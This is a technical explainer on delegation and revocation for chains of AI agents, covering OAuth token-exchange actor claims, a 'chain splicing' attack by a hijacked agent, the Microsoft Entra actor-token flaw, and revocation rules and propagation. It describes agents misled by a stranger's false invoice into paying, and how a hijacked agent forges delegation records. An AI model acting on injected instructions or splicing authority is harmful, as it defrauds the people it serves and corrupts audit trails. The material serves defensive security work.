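The impersonation entry leaves out P, and the entry for P's own account leaves out Alice. If P also worked for Alice's colleagues, nobody could tell from the log who wanted the payment. The payment service would also have to apply P's permissions whoever P was acting for, much as the operating system did with Hardy's compiler.

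An agent that requests a token exchange must send a token for the person it acts for, but a token for the agent itself is optional. Leaving out the agent's token can turn delegation into impersonation, and Jones and colleagues point out that delegation is impossible without it. Even if the agent sends both tokens, the authorization server decides whether the new token names both parties, and the payment service then has to copy both names into its log.

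### Nested actors

The token exchange standard, also known as RFC 8693, records delegation in a field called `act`, short for "actor". For P's payment, the relevant part of the token would look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-P",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-O"
    }
  }
}
```

The first `sub`, for "subject", is the person whose authority P is using. The outer `act` contains the current actor, P, and the `act` inside it contains O, which acted before P. In a longer chain, the earliest agent is the innermost.

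The authorization server builds the history one exchange at a time. O first gets a token with Alice as the subject and O as the actor. When O exchanges that token for one that P can use, the server makes P the outer actor and nests O inside it. The server signs the result, so P cannot edit the history.

Jones and colleagues also require a service deciding on access to consider only the current actor and the token's top-level fields, such as its subject and scope. Earlier actors are "informational only". The payment service may therefore check whether P can pay on Alice's behalf, but it must not refuse a payment because the history includes R, which reads strangers' mail.

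### Chain splicing

Chiradeep Chhaya (2026) warned the OAuth working group's mailing list about chain splicing, in which an authorization server signs a record of a delegation that never happened. Suppose O also works for Alice's colleague Bob and hands his refunds to another agent, N. The company then has two genuine chains, Alice–O–P and Bob–O–N. If O were hijacked, it could send the authorization server Alice's token together with N's credential from Bob's task. Both are valid, so the server would issue a token recording that N acts for Alice through O, even though nobody had forged a signature or edited a token.

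The full write-up, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, gives the example of a hospital where a cancer specialist's agent summarises lab results in clinical notes and a radiologist's agent writes reports on scans. A spliced token makes it appear that the specialist's agent passed work to the radiologist's agent, which might then gain access to cancer patients' records.

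The write-up lists five conditions for the attack:

1. Tokens carry nested actors from more than one hand-over.
2. An attacker controls an agent that takes part in several chains.
3. That agent can present one person's token together with an agent's credential from elsewhere.
4. The authorization server does not check that the two belong to the same task. The standard does not require it to.
5. Somebody relies on the history, for example in an audit or when deciding how far to trust a request.

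Chhaya believes that no mainstream authorization server checks the integrity of the chain. However, the analysis, done with help from two AI systems, is based on the text of the standard, and the write-up includes no test on a real server.

The accuracy of the recorded history depends on whether N cooperates. If O reuses a credential from Bob's task, N did nothing for Alice, and the record wrongly implicates N. The write-up also includes cases in which N cooperates by giving O a fresh credential. N is then acting on Alice's token at O's request, so the record correctly shows who did what, but nobody gave O permission to involve N.

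### Was the history meant for access control?

Chhaya expected critics to say that the history was never meant for access control under the standard, so a service that relies on it that way has made its own mistake. Chhaya replies that identity data in a log never stays merely informational. Auditors use it, and hospitals and other regulated organisations have to keep trustworthy logs. Companies also increasingly use software that checks whether a person was involved or how many agents handled a request.

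The reply is convincing for audits but weaker for access, because a service that grants access based on earlier actors is breaking an explicit rule. The objection is also incomplete, because splicing makes N the current actor, which services are supposed to consider. In another of the write-up's examples, a storage service shared by many companies checks only the customer's name at the top level of the token. The splice still gives another company's agent access to that customer's files, so the attack can work even if nobody relies on the history.

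Two members of the working group answered in detail. Ayesha Dissanayaka, who is developing a draft on agents that act for users, agreed that the missing check is a "structural blind spot". Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services agreed that the standard's security advice needs more detail, but was not convinced that it needs more mandatory requirements. Because agents choose their helpers unpredictably, Lombardo thinks each authorization server should weigh the risk and decide whether to accept an exchange. Lombardo also wanted any standard for chains of actors to have its own draft.

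Chhaya accepted this and asked only that the guidance name the attacks, since developers can't weigh a risk they don't know about. These were individual opinions, not a decision by the group.

### Five repairs

The proposed repairs provide different kinds of proof, and not all of it is available to the service that receives the token.

| Repair | What it proves | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Naming permitted next actors | Alice's token allows P to act for her | The authorization server, during the exchange |
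| Signed receipts | A particular server added P to the history | Any service that trusts that server |
| Hash-linked actor chain | P itself signed its step | Later participants, and auditors who have the signed steps |
| Delegation records | The server approved the hand-over and its limits, and optionally O did too | Services and auditors that can check the signatures |
| Server-side ledger | The company has a record of the hand-over | Anyone who can query the ledger |

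**Naming permitted next actors.** The token exchange standard already has an optional field, `may_act`, for naming who may act next. If Alice's token named only P in this field, the server could refuse a request that presents N. Chhaya notes that the field lets the server confirm which agent is acting, but not how O got its credential. The check also fails if the attacker controls the agent named in the field.

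Dissanayaka's more practical objection is that O often finds out which helpers it needs only while working, so nobody can list them in advance. Dissanayaka suggests that O ask the server for a new token each time it needs a helper. The server would check its policy or ask Alice, then address the token to that one helper. Chhaya agrees, provided the server checks whether O may choose that helper, because otherwise a hijacked O could ask for a token addressed to N. This method adds a call to the server at every hand-over.

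**Signed receipts.** *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that each authorization server sign a receipt for the agent it adds. Each receipt contains the subject, the agent, the time and a hash of the previous receipt, so the receipts form a chain, just as parent hashes link tokens.

Receipts are most useful when a chain crosses company boundaries. If another company's server issues the token that D presents to Alice's ledger service, the ledger service would normally have to trust that server's account of every earlier step. With receipts, the ledger service can check that Alice's company signed the steps for O and P, so the other company's server can't fabricate them.

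A spliced step would still get a valid receipt, because the server that accepted the mismatched tokens also signs the receipt. McGuinness warns that receipts do not show what earlier agents were allowed to do, and that a compromised server can attach genuine old receipts to a new token for the same chain. The April version of the draft was due to expire on 29 October 2026.

**Hash-linked actor chains.** *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) has the agents sign as well. In the draft's "verified" form, each agent signs a proof of its own step, and the token carries a running hash that ties the new proof to the earlier ones. In the simpler "declared" form, anyone checking the history must rely on the server alone. Every token in a task also carries an identifier that the server creates at the start.

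The verified form should stop a hijacked O that has only a copy of N's credential, because O cannot sign N's step. It would not stop O if N cooperated, and it depends on someone keeping the signed proofs until an auditor needs them.

An agent joins the chain only when it acts towards another party, so C would not appear if it received an invoice but never called D. An optional signed acknowledgement can show that C accepted the task. The draft does not define how branches merge, so C's work for R and for P would appear in separate tokens. The draft expires on 17 December 2026.

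**Delegation records.** The draft by Liu and colleagues adds a list of records next to the nested actors. Each record names the agent that delegated authority and the agent that received it, and gives the time and the limits. An investigator could see from these records that O capped P's payments at $500, which the nested actors don't show.

The authorization server signs every record, and the delegating agent can sign too. With both signatures, neither the server nor O could invent a hand-over alone or later deny one. Without O's signature, anyone reading the record must again trust the server alone. A hijacked O would sign a hand-over to N, so its signature does little against splicing. The server can also pause and ask Alice to approve a new agent, a risky operation or a hand-over to another company, which might protect better against splicing. This version of the draft covers only chains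 in which each agent has one parent.

**A server-side ledger.** Chhaya's write-up also suggests that companies keep their own authoritative record of hand-overs and check incoming histories against it. A ledger could easily show that C has two parents. But if it only copied the authorization server's exchanges, it would include the spliced one. To catch splicing, the company would have to record each hand-over separately from the exchange, ideally with confirmation from both agents. The ledger doesn't help an outside company that cannot query it, and whoever runs it can see every hand-over.

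### What a full chain gives away

If every token contained the full history, every service that D called would learn about O, P and C. The names alone could reveal which suppliers a company uses, how it checks invoices and which tasks it sends to outside firms. Lombardo raised this as a reason not to make chains compulsory everywhere. McGuinness warns that receipts can also contain identifiers of agents' keys. These identifiers stay the same between requests, so services could use them to track an agent over time. The draft advises leaving them out unless someone has assessed that risk for the services receiving them.

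Prasad and colleagues let a company choose whether to show the whole chain, a part that the authorization server selects for each recipient, or only the current actor. Their example of partial disclosure is a merger review, where the names of the firms involved could reveal the deal. However, if the token leaves R out, a service cannot treat requests involving R more cautiously.

Chhaya argues that a server that hides a step should record this in a signed note, because otherwise nobody can tell a legitimate omission from a splice.

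Too little disclosure is also a problem. *OAuth Authorization Request Delegation Chain* (Zehavi, 2026) describes requests for access that pass through intermediaries. The server that asks the user for consent can identify only the nearest intermediary, not the program that will end up with the response, so Alice could approve access for a program she has never heard of.

### Microsoft's actor tokens

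Microsoft's Entra ID manages logins for organisations that use Microsoft's cloud and gives each one a separate area, called a tenant. In July 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a security researcher, found a way to act as any user in almost any tenant. The case involved ordinary Microsoft services rather than AI agents.

Mollema (2025) explains in *One Token to rule them all* that Exchange, Microsoft's mail system, could request an "actor token" for calling other Microsoft services on a user's behalf. Exchange put this token inside a second one that named the user. The second token was unsigned, so anyone who held the actor token could fill in any user's name.

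The second token also named a tenant, but an older interface to Entra's directory did not check that the actor token came from that tenant. A token from Mollema's test tenant therefore worked in other organisations, even for impersonating their top administrators.

Victims would have had little evidence. Entra logged nothing when it issued an actor token, and reading data through the old interface left no trace in the victim's tenant. Changes usually left a log entry, but it combined the administrator's user name with the display name of Exchange. Mollema and other researchers used this combination to write a search for possible abuse. Anyone who did not know to look for it would have concluded that the administrator had made the change.

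The tokens lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke them sooner. Organisations' rules about who may log in, and from where, did not apply to the tokens.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide three days later. In August, Microsoft stopped issuing actor tokens for the old interface to applications using the kind of credential Mollema had used. Microsoft's *Azure Entra Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), the official notice for the flaw (CVE-2025-55241), states that customers need to do nothing. Microsoft later raised the severity score from 9.0 to 10.0, the maximum, because it had wrongly marked the attack as complex.

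Tom Gallagher of Microsoft told The Stack, a technology news site, that the company had fixed the faulty check, sped up the retirement of the old protocol and found no evidence of abuse. Customers cannot confirm that nobody read their data, because reading it left no logs on their side. Microsoft already knew that this kind of access was risky. Six days before Mollema's report, *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* (Kannan, 2025) described the company's work to remove it.

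Chhaya first cited this case as a precedent for chain splicing. Lombardo objected that the causes were the unsigned token and the missing tenant check, and Chhaya conceded that the connection was weaker than first presented. The case is better evidence of how impersonation can corrupt a log. The tenant check matters for agents too. Alice's ledger service would have much the same flaw if it accepted a valid token from any company's server without checking whether that server may issue tokens for Alice.

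### The agent, the authority and the cause

After a suspicious payment, an investigator will want to know which agent made the call, whose authority it used and what caused it. For the stranger's $450, a perfect delegation chain would show that P made the payment with Alice's authority, passed through O, but it would not include the stranger.

The investigator needs a record of what the agents read and wrote to find the cause. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a design that provides part of this record. The software that hosts an agent computes a hash of each output, then uses a key the model never holds to sign a record containing that hash, the host's name, the time and the parent agent.

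If R's host had signed R's report to O and the company had kept the text, the investigator could show that R sent exactly that text, including the false invoice. That would be a strong clue but would not prove that the invoice caused the payment, because O had read many other things. The signature would not show that the text was safe either. Liu and Yu stress that the host also signs outputs dictated by an attacker, and that their system cannot prevent prompt injection.

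They also compare ways to prove a hand-over between two organisations. In the simplest, a signed linked list, the child's host signs a record that includes a hash of the parent's record. A variant uses a hash of the whole history instead. In the third design, both hosts sign the same statement *τ*, where *H* is a hash function:

*τ = (purpose label, H(parent's record), child's record without these signatures)*

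*signatures = (Sign(parent's key, τ), Sign(child's key, τ))*

Suppose a thief steals the signing key of D's company. With either of the simpler designs, the thief can take any record from Alice's company, hash it and sign a false record that her company gave D a task. With the co-signed design, the thief would also need a signature from Alice's company. Liu and Yu prove that a service would accept the false record only if the thief forged that signature.

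The proof fails if the thief has both companies' keys. The design also requires only one signature when both agents belong to the same organisation, so it would not stop O from splicing N into Alice's chain.

Their software rejected all 27,000 altered records, which they say mainly shows that the program follows its own rules. They also ran 30 tasks with a live model, in which a parent agent called a child agent that used an MCP tool. The average task took 813 milliseconds with co-signing and 771 without any signed records. The simpler linked list took 826 milliseconds despite doing less work, so chance may explain much of the difference. All the services ran on one computer, standing in for separate organisations.

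In another test, on three Amazon servers in separate data centre zones, all 1,000 co-signed chains passed the checks. Creating the records took about 3.7 milliseconds and verifying them took about 5. The design's larger drawback is that the parent's host must be online at every hand-over to another organisation, because the hand-over fails if the host does not sign.

### Attribution and responsibility

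Even a complete record would not settle who is responsible for the $450. P stayed within its limits. R reported a false invoice, and O passed it on. Alice's company let agents pay invoices without comparing them with purchase orders, and the stranger wrote the message. Signed records can establish each of these steps, but they contain no rule for dividing the loss.

False records can make this worse. Liu and Yu point out that a forged chain can direct blame at the wrong organisation and delay withdrawing access from the agent that should lose it. A genuine signature from O's host connects the hand-over to the company that runs O, but it doesn't show that anyone there intended it, because the host produces the same signature whether O is following Alice's instructions or a stranger's. A person's signature on a payment order, by contrast, normally shows that they meant to pay. Alice's company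 and its suppliers would have to agree in their contracts who pays for losses caused by a hijacked agent, or leave it to a court.

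## Deciding whose authority a revocation should remove

Suppose Alice's company traces the $450 payment to R's false report, and at 17:10 it withdraws all the authority R had given C. C also works for P and has passed some of its authority to D. If the company cuts off both C and D, it could stop invoice checks that P legitimately needs, but leaving both alone could preserve a permission that came only from R.

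### Taking back a database privilege

Database designers faced this problem in the 1970s. In System R, an IBM database, whoever created a table could let other users read or change it, and could also let them pass on these privileges. Griffiths and Wade proposed in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (1976) that revoking a grant should leave the system as if the grant had never been made. Suppose a table's owner gives a privilege to Ken, who gives it to Lena. If the owner takes it back from Ken, Lena loses it too, because Ken would have had nothing to give her. But if Ken had also received the privilege from Max, who had his own grant from the owner, before giving it to Lena, Ken and Lena both keep it.

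Checking only whether Ken has another grant left can fail, because Lena might have given the privilege back to him. Each would then hold a grant from the other, and neither would hold one from the owner. Griffiths and Wade prevent this by recording the time of each grant. A grant survives only if the person who made it still holds an earlier grant of the same privilege. Suppose the owner grants the privilege to Ken at time 5, Ken grants it to Lena at 10, and Lena grants it back to Ken at 15. If the owner revokes the first grant, Ken has no grant earlier than 15, so his grant to Lena is removed, and then so is hers to him.

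The system decides separately for each privilege whether a revocation removes it. In one example, two people give a user the right to delete rows, the first at time 20 and the second at time 30, and the user passes it on at time 25. If the first person revokes the grant, the final recipient can no longer delete rows, because the user's remaining grant came after the user passed the right on. The recipient can still read the rows, because a third person had given the user the right to read at time 15.

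In 1978 Ronald Fagin showed that this mechanism could remove privileges that people should have kept. If someone granted the same privilege to the same person twice, the system kept only the earlier grant. Suppose the owner grants Ken a privilege at time 1, Ken grants it to Lena at time 2, Max grants it to Ken at time 3, and Ken grants it to Lena again at time 4. If the owner then revokes the grant made at time 1, Lena should keep the privilege, because Max's grant was enough to let Ken make the second grant to her. But the system recorded only Ken's first grant to Lena, which came before Max's, so she loses the privilege. Fagin's version keeps repeated grants, and he proved it correct.

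### Eight kinds of revocation

Griffiths and Wade's rule is one of several that an owner might want. *Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies revocations into eight kinds, based on three choices with two options each. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) gives formal definitions.

| Choice | First option | Second option |
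|---|---|---|
| Does the removal spread? | Local: only the named recipient loses authority | Global: people who depended on the recipient lose it too |
| Does authority from others survive? | Weak: the recipient keeps it | Strong: the revoker also removes grants made by people who depend on the revoker |
| How does the removal work? | Delete: the system erases the grant | Negative: a ban suspends the grant until someone lifts it |

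The right choice depends on the reason for the revocation. If an employee moves to another job, colleagues should usually keep the permissions that the employee gave them. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) therefore adds a revocation that does not spread and instead reissues the employee's grants in the name of the person who revokes. If O replaced R with a newer program, this revocation would let C keep working with O as its parent. However, the records then name people as the source of grants they never made, so Bertino and colleagues suggest telling the revoker about these grants or logging who originally made them.

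*Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, by Cramer and Casini, explains that if an employee abused their permissions, it makes more sense to also remove the permissions they gave to others. The paper also finds that the effect of a strong global revocation can depend on an accident of timing. Suppose O gives the same permission to P and C, and then revokes P's. C loses even the permission it got directly from O if P had passed it a copy a moment earlier, but otherwise keeps it. Agents that hand over work within seconds could easily run into this problem.

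Current software makes different choices. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a cascading revocation follows the chain of grants, but users may keep a privilege they also received through others, according to the manual page *REVOKE*. HashiCorp's Vault, which stores secrets and issues tokens, arranges tokens in a tree. HashiCorp explains that revoking a token also revokes all its child tokens, so that nobody can escape revocation by creating more. Its *token revoke* page describes an option that leaves the children working. A Vault token has at most one parent, so the tree cannot represent C's position.

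### Which agents depended on a hand-over

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for agents with several parents. They treat each hand-over as an edge in the delegation graph. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one path of valid edges leads to it from a root, such as Alice. If *G* is the graph and *reach(G)* is the set of agents that some root can reach, then revoking an edge *e* should remove this set:

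*T(e, G) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})*

The sign ∖ means "without", so these are the agents that a root could reach before the revocation but not after it. They are exactly the agents for which every path from a root uses *e*. If removing *e* makes an agent unreachable, every path to it used *e*. Conversely, if every path to an agent used *e*, removing *e* makes it unreachable. A program can find the set by searching the graph twice, once with *e* and once without it.

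Suppose the agents in the invoice example also have permission to look up suppliers in a register at Alice's company. Alice grants it to O, O passes it to R and P, both pass it to C, and C passes it to D. The table compares VERA's rule with two simpler ones. A tree cascade removes the permission from the agent that received the revoked hand-over and from every agent below it. A local cascade does the same but stops at the edge of Alice's company, so it never reaches D.

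| Withdrawn hand-over | VERA's rule removes | Tree cascade removes | Local cascade removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R to C | Nobody | C and D | C |
| P to C | Nobody | C and D | C |
| Both R to C and P to C | C and D | C and D | C |
| O to R | R | R, C and D | R and C |

If the company withdraws only R's hand-over to C, the path from Alice through O, P and C to D remains intact, so C and D can keep using the register.

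Withdrawing both hand-overs to C removes C and D, although withdrawing either one alone removes nobody. A program that calculated each revocation separately on the original graph and then combined the results would therefore leave both agents with access. To avoid this, it could remove both hand-overs before searching, or update the graph after the first revocation. Liu, Yu and Jiang tested withdrawing almost 40,000 sets of two to four hand-overs in random graphs, and the faulty method missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. They don't present this as a real-world rate. The error is most likely to matter in an emergency, when a company withdraws several hand-overs at once.

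### One permission at a time

The register is the only permission that C received from both parents. The graphs differ between permissions, so a service has to apply the rule to each one separately.

| C's permission | Received from | After R's hand-overs to C end |
|---|---|---|
| Look up suppliers in the register | R and P | C keeps it |
| Read the March invoices | R | C loses it |
| Check whether a payment went through | P | C keeps it |

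With a single graph of which agents work together, C would wrongly still be able to read the invoices. VERA therefore records the resource, the action and any limits for each hand-over. The limits matter if, for example, R's grant of the register ran until 18:00 and P's until 17:30, because C should now lose access at 17:30.

Unlike Griffiths and Wade's rule, VERA's ignores the order in which grants were made. In Griffiths and Wade's example of the right to delete rows, the final recipient would keep that right under VERA because an unbroken path of grants exists now, even though part of it did not exist when the user passed the right on. A company that wants every grant to have been valid when it was made needs Griffiths and Wade's rule.

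Griffiths and Wade also noticed that a grantor may want to keep control of one particular chain, so they proposed optional labels. Revoking a labelled grant also revokes any grants made under the same label, even if the person in the middle has the privilege from another source. The chained tokens in Asor's and Niyikiza's drafts behave much like labelled grants, because each token contains the fingerprint of a single parent token. If C made D's register token from the one it got from R, D's token fails when R's hand-over ends, although D should keep its access under VERA's rule. To restore D's access, C would have to make a new token from the one it got from P. Liu, Yu and Jiang acknowledge that authority tied to a particular path needs a different formula.

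Keeping C running also creates a risk that C will use P's permission to finish a check that R requested, even though R's authority has been withdrawn. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe this as laundering the withdrawn authority through a shared agent. They allow work to continue only if it explicitly switches to a source of authority that is valid without the withdrawn one. For C, this would mean dropping R's checks unless P also wants them.

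### Evidence from replayed workflows

Liu, Yu and Jiang tested VERA on LangGraph workflows. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, which produced 500 traces. In 13 combinations, at least one agent had more than one parent, and in 8, agents from different companies shared a helper. They then replayed the traces and withdrew 1,960 edges, one at a time. The tree cascade removed the right agents in 36% of cases and the local cascade in 49%.

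In 320 of these withdrawals, a shared agent still had another parent. VERA's rule always kept that agent, while the tree cascade always cut it off. In 880, the revocation should have removed one or more agents at another company, and the local cascade always missed at least one of them.

The 320 cases probably represent only 16 different situations, and the 880 only 44, because the 20 repeats were deterministic. The failures also follow from the definitions, since a tree cascade removes a shared agent even if it has another parent. The replay shows that an existing framework can produce the records the rule needs. It can't show how often companies share agents between tasks or withdraw one hand-over while another remains, because the researchers chose the workflows and withdrawals themselves.

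They also scanned the code of 28 LangGraph applications written by other people and extracted 47 graphs, 31 of which contained a step that could follow more than one other step. This suggests that sharing is common, but the graphs show the order in which code runs, not who authorised whom. Most of the graphs also contained loops, which VERA's rule cannot handle until someone unrolls them into separate runs.

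The rule can identify D, but D's company also needs evidence that the result is correct, which VERA can supply as a signed proof. For each agent that keeps its authority, the proof includes one intact path from a root. For each agent that loses its authority, it includes a complete list of the agent's parents, signed by the agent's own company, so nobody can hide a parent that still supports it. A signed roster of all the agents prevents anyone from leaving one out. In the replayed workflows, the checking software rejected all 760 attempts to use an unauthorised signature or omit a parent. For a graph of 2,000 agents, it took about two milliseconds to work out which agents to remove and half a second to check the proof. The proof covers only revocations that have already reached the company checking it, and it assumes that no company signs contradictory records.

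### Cutting more than one hand-over

If a thief has C's key, the company needs to remove C itself, even if a hand-over from P or another parent is still valid. Liu, Yu and Jiang agree that removing a whole agent, or even a whole company, is a better response to a stolen key than removing an edge. HashiCorp's *Token authentication* describes an even less selective revocation. If a company believes that attackers have got into its GitHub organisation, it can revoke every token that Vault issued through GitHub logins.

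A second path is also a poor reason to trust an agent if the same attacker created both paths. Suppose a hijacked O tells both R and P to give the register permission to a rogue agent, N. Withdrawing R's hand-over to N leaves N with access through P. The two paths are not independent, because both pass through O. Withdrawing Alice's grant to O would remove O, R, P and N, along with C and D. That is the right result if nobody can tell which of O's hand-overs were genuine.

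In the first few minutes the company may not know whether C is hijacked or has only received bad data from R. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use, so a company can restrict a suspect agent before deciding whether to revoke anything. Bertino and colleagues' negative grants served a similar purpose, since removing one restored the permission it had blocked. For agents that can spend money, it seems sensible to suspend widely at first and restore agents as they are cleared, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than a fraudulent payment. The case for wide suspension is weaker for an agent that only looks up suppliers, particularly if many other tasks depend on it.

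### When every parent must agree

VERA's rule works only when one parent's permission is enough. Suppose that P may change a supplier's bank details only if both Alice and her manager have approved. If the manager withdraws approval, P should stop, but the rule would let P continue because the path from Alice is intact.

Zhu and Wang deal with this by listing the smallest sets of roots that are sufficient to authorize an agent. If either person's approval is enough, the list is {Alice} and {manager}. If both must approve, the list is just {Alice, manager}. If any two of three approvers are enough, it contains the three possible pairs. An agent may keep its authority as long as every approval in at least one set still stands. The delegation graph can look the same in all these cases, so the company has to record the policy along with the hand-overs.

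### Why current permissions are not enough

An up-to-date list of what each agent may do is not enough to determine whose access a revocation should remove. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows why with two examples. In the first, an organisation authorises Agent 1, which authorises Agent 2 to export some data. In the second, the organisation has also authorised Agent 2 directly. The agents' current permissions are the same in both cases, but if the organisation withdraws its grant to Agent 1, Agent 2 should lose its access in the first case and keep it in the second.

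Even a list of which agents are connected to which others, directly or through intermediaries, would not distinguish the two cases. Choi and colleagues prove that the number of different sets of grants that can produce the same list grows very quickly with the number of agents. Suppose authority runs in a single chain from a root through *N* agents. A direct grant from an earlier member of the chain to a later one adds no new connection, since the earlier one could already reach the later one. There are *N(N − 1)/2* possible shortcuts of this kind, and any combination of them may exist, so at least *2^(N(N − 1)/2)* different sets of grants produce the same list. If someone later revokes every other grant to the agent a shortcut would reach, that agent keeps its access only if the shortcut exists.

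With five agents, as in Alice's task, there are 10 possible shortcuts, so 1,024 different sets of grants look identical. Recording which shortcuts exist takes 10 bits. For 1,000 agents it takes about 62 kilobytes per permission, so a company has no need to discard the information. Allowing each agent only one parent would reduce the storage, but C could not then have a second source of authority.

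The company must also decide what happens if it restores a grant. Suppose Alice cancels O's authority at 17:10 and approves O again at 17:20. If the system deleted O's hand-overs at 17:10, O has to make new ones. If it only marked them inactive, R, P, C and D regain their access at 17:20, which Alice may not expect. Choi and colleagues analyse both rules, and storage grows at the same rate under each.

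They also tested whether language models can keep track of this. Their test cases came in pairs with the same current permissions, the same later revocation and the same question, but opposite correct answers. A model had to answer both correctly to score. GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right when given the full history and none when given a summary of at most 256 tokens. No model could have done better with the summaries, because the two in each pair were identical.

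In a harder test, two open-weight models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, had to maintain their own records as grants and revocations came in. The records had a size limit, but an exact record would have fit. The models got 57 and 61 of 96 pairs right using their own records, compared with 94 and 88 when they were given an exact one. Some of their records were wrong, and the models also made mistakes when their records were good enough to give the right answer. The cases were synthetic and few models were tested, but the results are a good reason not to rely on O's memory or a summary of its conversation to track who gave C its permissions. An ordinary database can store the hand-overs exactly, and the service that permits or refuses C's requests can consult it.

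## Making revocation take effect

Suppose Alice cancels the whole task at 17:10. Her company's authorization server can mark every token in the task as revoked within a second, but the payment service will keep accepting P's token until it expires at 17:30 unless the service is notified of the revocation.

### Five ways to find out

The simplest arrangement is to wait for the token to expire. The payment service checks the token's signature and expiry time and never contacts the authorization server, so P can keep paying until 17:30.

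The service can also ask the authorization server about the token at every use, which OAuth calls introspection. A revocation then takes effect at the next request. But while the server is unreachable, the service must either refuse legitimate payments or accept tokens it cannot check.

A status list is a file in which the issuer marks the credentials it has revoked. The payment service downloads a copy every few minutes and looks tokens up locally. This uses few resources, but the copy may be out of date, especially if it has passed through several caches. *OpenAgenet* (2026), an architecture for networks of agents, therefore recommends that the result of every check include where the status came from, when it was observed and how fresh it is.

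With pushed events, the issuer sends a signed message as soon as it revokes something. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework standard defines such messages and also lets a receiver collect waiting messages by polling.

With heartbeats, a parent agent regularly signs a short message while it is running, and services refuse any child agent that cannot present a recent one. The child loses access when the messages stop, so nobody has to send a revocation.

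### How long a revoked token still works

Let *L* be the token's remaining lifetime when the company revokes it, *r* the interval at which the service refreshes its information, and *d* the time the revocation takes to appear in that information. In the worst case, the service refreshes just before the revocation appears and has to wait for the next refresh, so it finds out after *r + d*. The token stops working after *L* in any case. Therefore:

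*exposure ≤ min(L, r + d)*

For P's token, *L* is 20 minutes. The other values in the table are only examples.

| How the payment service finds out | *r* | *d* | Token fails by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | Never refreshes | – | 17:30 |
| Asks the server at every payment | 0 | 1 second | 17:10:01 |
| Downloads a status list every 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 17:16 |
| Receives pushed events | 0 | 10 seconds | 17:10:10 |
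| Receives pushed events, but this one gets lost | 0 | Unlimited | 17:30 |

If a service caches the server's answers, *r* rises from zero to the length of time it keeps them. If the network fails, *r + d* has no upper limit and only the token's lifetime protects Alice. A short lifetime is therefore worth having even with a fast revocation system. In twenty minutes, an agent that sends two calls a second can still send 2,400 before its token expires.

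### Fresh lifetimes along a chain

The formula covers a single token, but a chain of tokens can last much longer. Suppose every token is valid for 30 minutes from its creation, and each agent creates its child's token just before its own expires. If O receives a token at 17:00, it lasts until 17:30. P's then lasts until almost 18:00, C's until almost 18:30 and D's until almost 19:00. In general, if each token lasts for *T* and there are *n* hops, including the one from Alice to O, authority can last for almost *n × T*. If the services rely on expiry alone, Alice's cancellation at 17:10 may not take full effect until almost 19:00.

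Attenuation prevents this if it covers expiry times as well as permissions. D's token then also expires by 17:30, however late C creates it. Asor's draft has this rule, and so does Yakung's March 2026 draft, *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*. If the task takes longer than half an hour, O must return to the authorization server for a new token and then pass new tokens down the chain. That may be inconvenient, but it gives the server a chance to refuse the renewal.

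### An acknowledged revocation that stopped nothing

For pushed events, it is easy to measure the wrong delay. The issuer can see when a receiver acknowledges the message, but *d* runs until the service that decides on requests starts refusing them. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The sender queues a message about it.
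3. The receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver checks and stores it.
5. Every gateway that guards a tool starts refusing the revoked authority.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set observation period.

The researchers tested what happens if the process breaks down between the fourth and fifth stages. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent a revocation to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The researchers blocked the second receiver's connection to its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the message, so the revocation appeared to have arrived. Yet 112 of the next 225 calls went through, and each of those created a file or a database row. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in another 30 on a second set of machines. Once they removed the block, the gateways refused everything.

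The figure of roughly half is the share of calls that the researchers had assigned to the four cut-off gateways, so it does not estimate how often revocation fails. The experiment shows that a revocation can be acknowledged and still fail completely at some of the gateways. A monitor that sees only the first four stages could not detect this, because those stages look the same whether or not the gateways receive the update.

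They also ran a live agent, using GPT-4.1 mini, on ten file and database tasks. After a normal revocation, it attempted 31 more calls, and the gateways refused them all. With the faulty hand-over, it made 344 calls, 145 of which changed something. Polling would not have fixed the fault, because a message is no longer waiting to be collected once the receiver has acknowledged it. Liu, Yu and Zhang suggest that a company list the gateways concerned and collect a receipt from each before it calls a revocation complete.

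### Heartbeats from parent to child

A gateway that has lost its connection can still enforce a revocation if its default is to refuse. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes a way to do this:

1. Every 10 seconds, O signs a heartbeat containing the number of the current ten-second period.
2. When P wants to pay a supplier, the payment service sends it a random value. P signs this value together with O's latest heartbeat.
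3. The payment service checks both signatures, checks that P's credential belongs to a child of O, and refuses the request if the heartbeat is too old. It needs only its own clock and a stored copy of O's public key.

With *W* as the greatest permitted age of a heartbeat, *h* as the interval between heartbeats and *ε* as the largest clock error, a child can outlast its parent by at most:

*W + h + ε*

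If *W* is 30 seconds, *h* is 10 seconds and *ε* is 1 second, P fails within 41 seconds of O's shutdown, even if the payment service can reach only P. In effect, the heartbeat is a very short-lived token that O must keep renewing.

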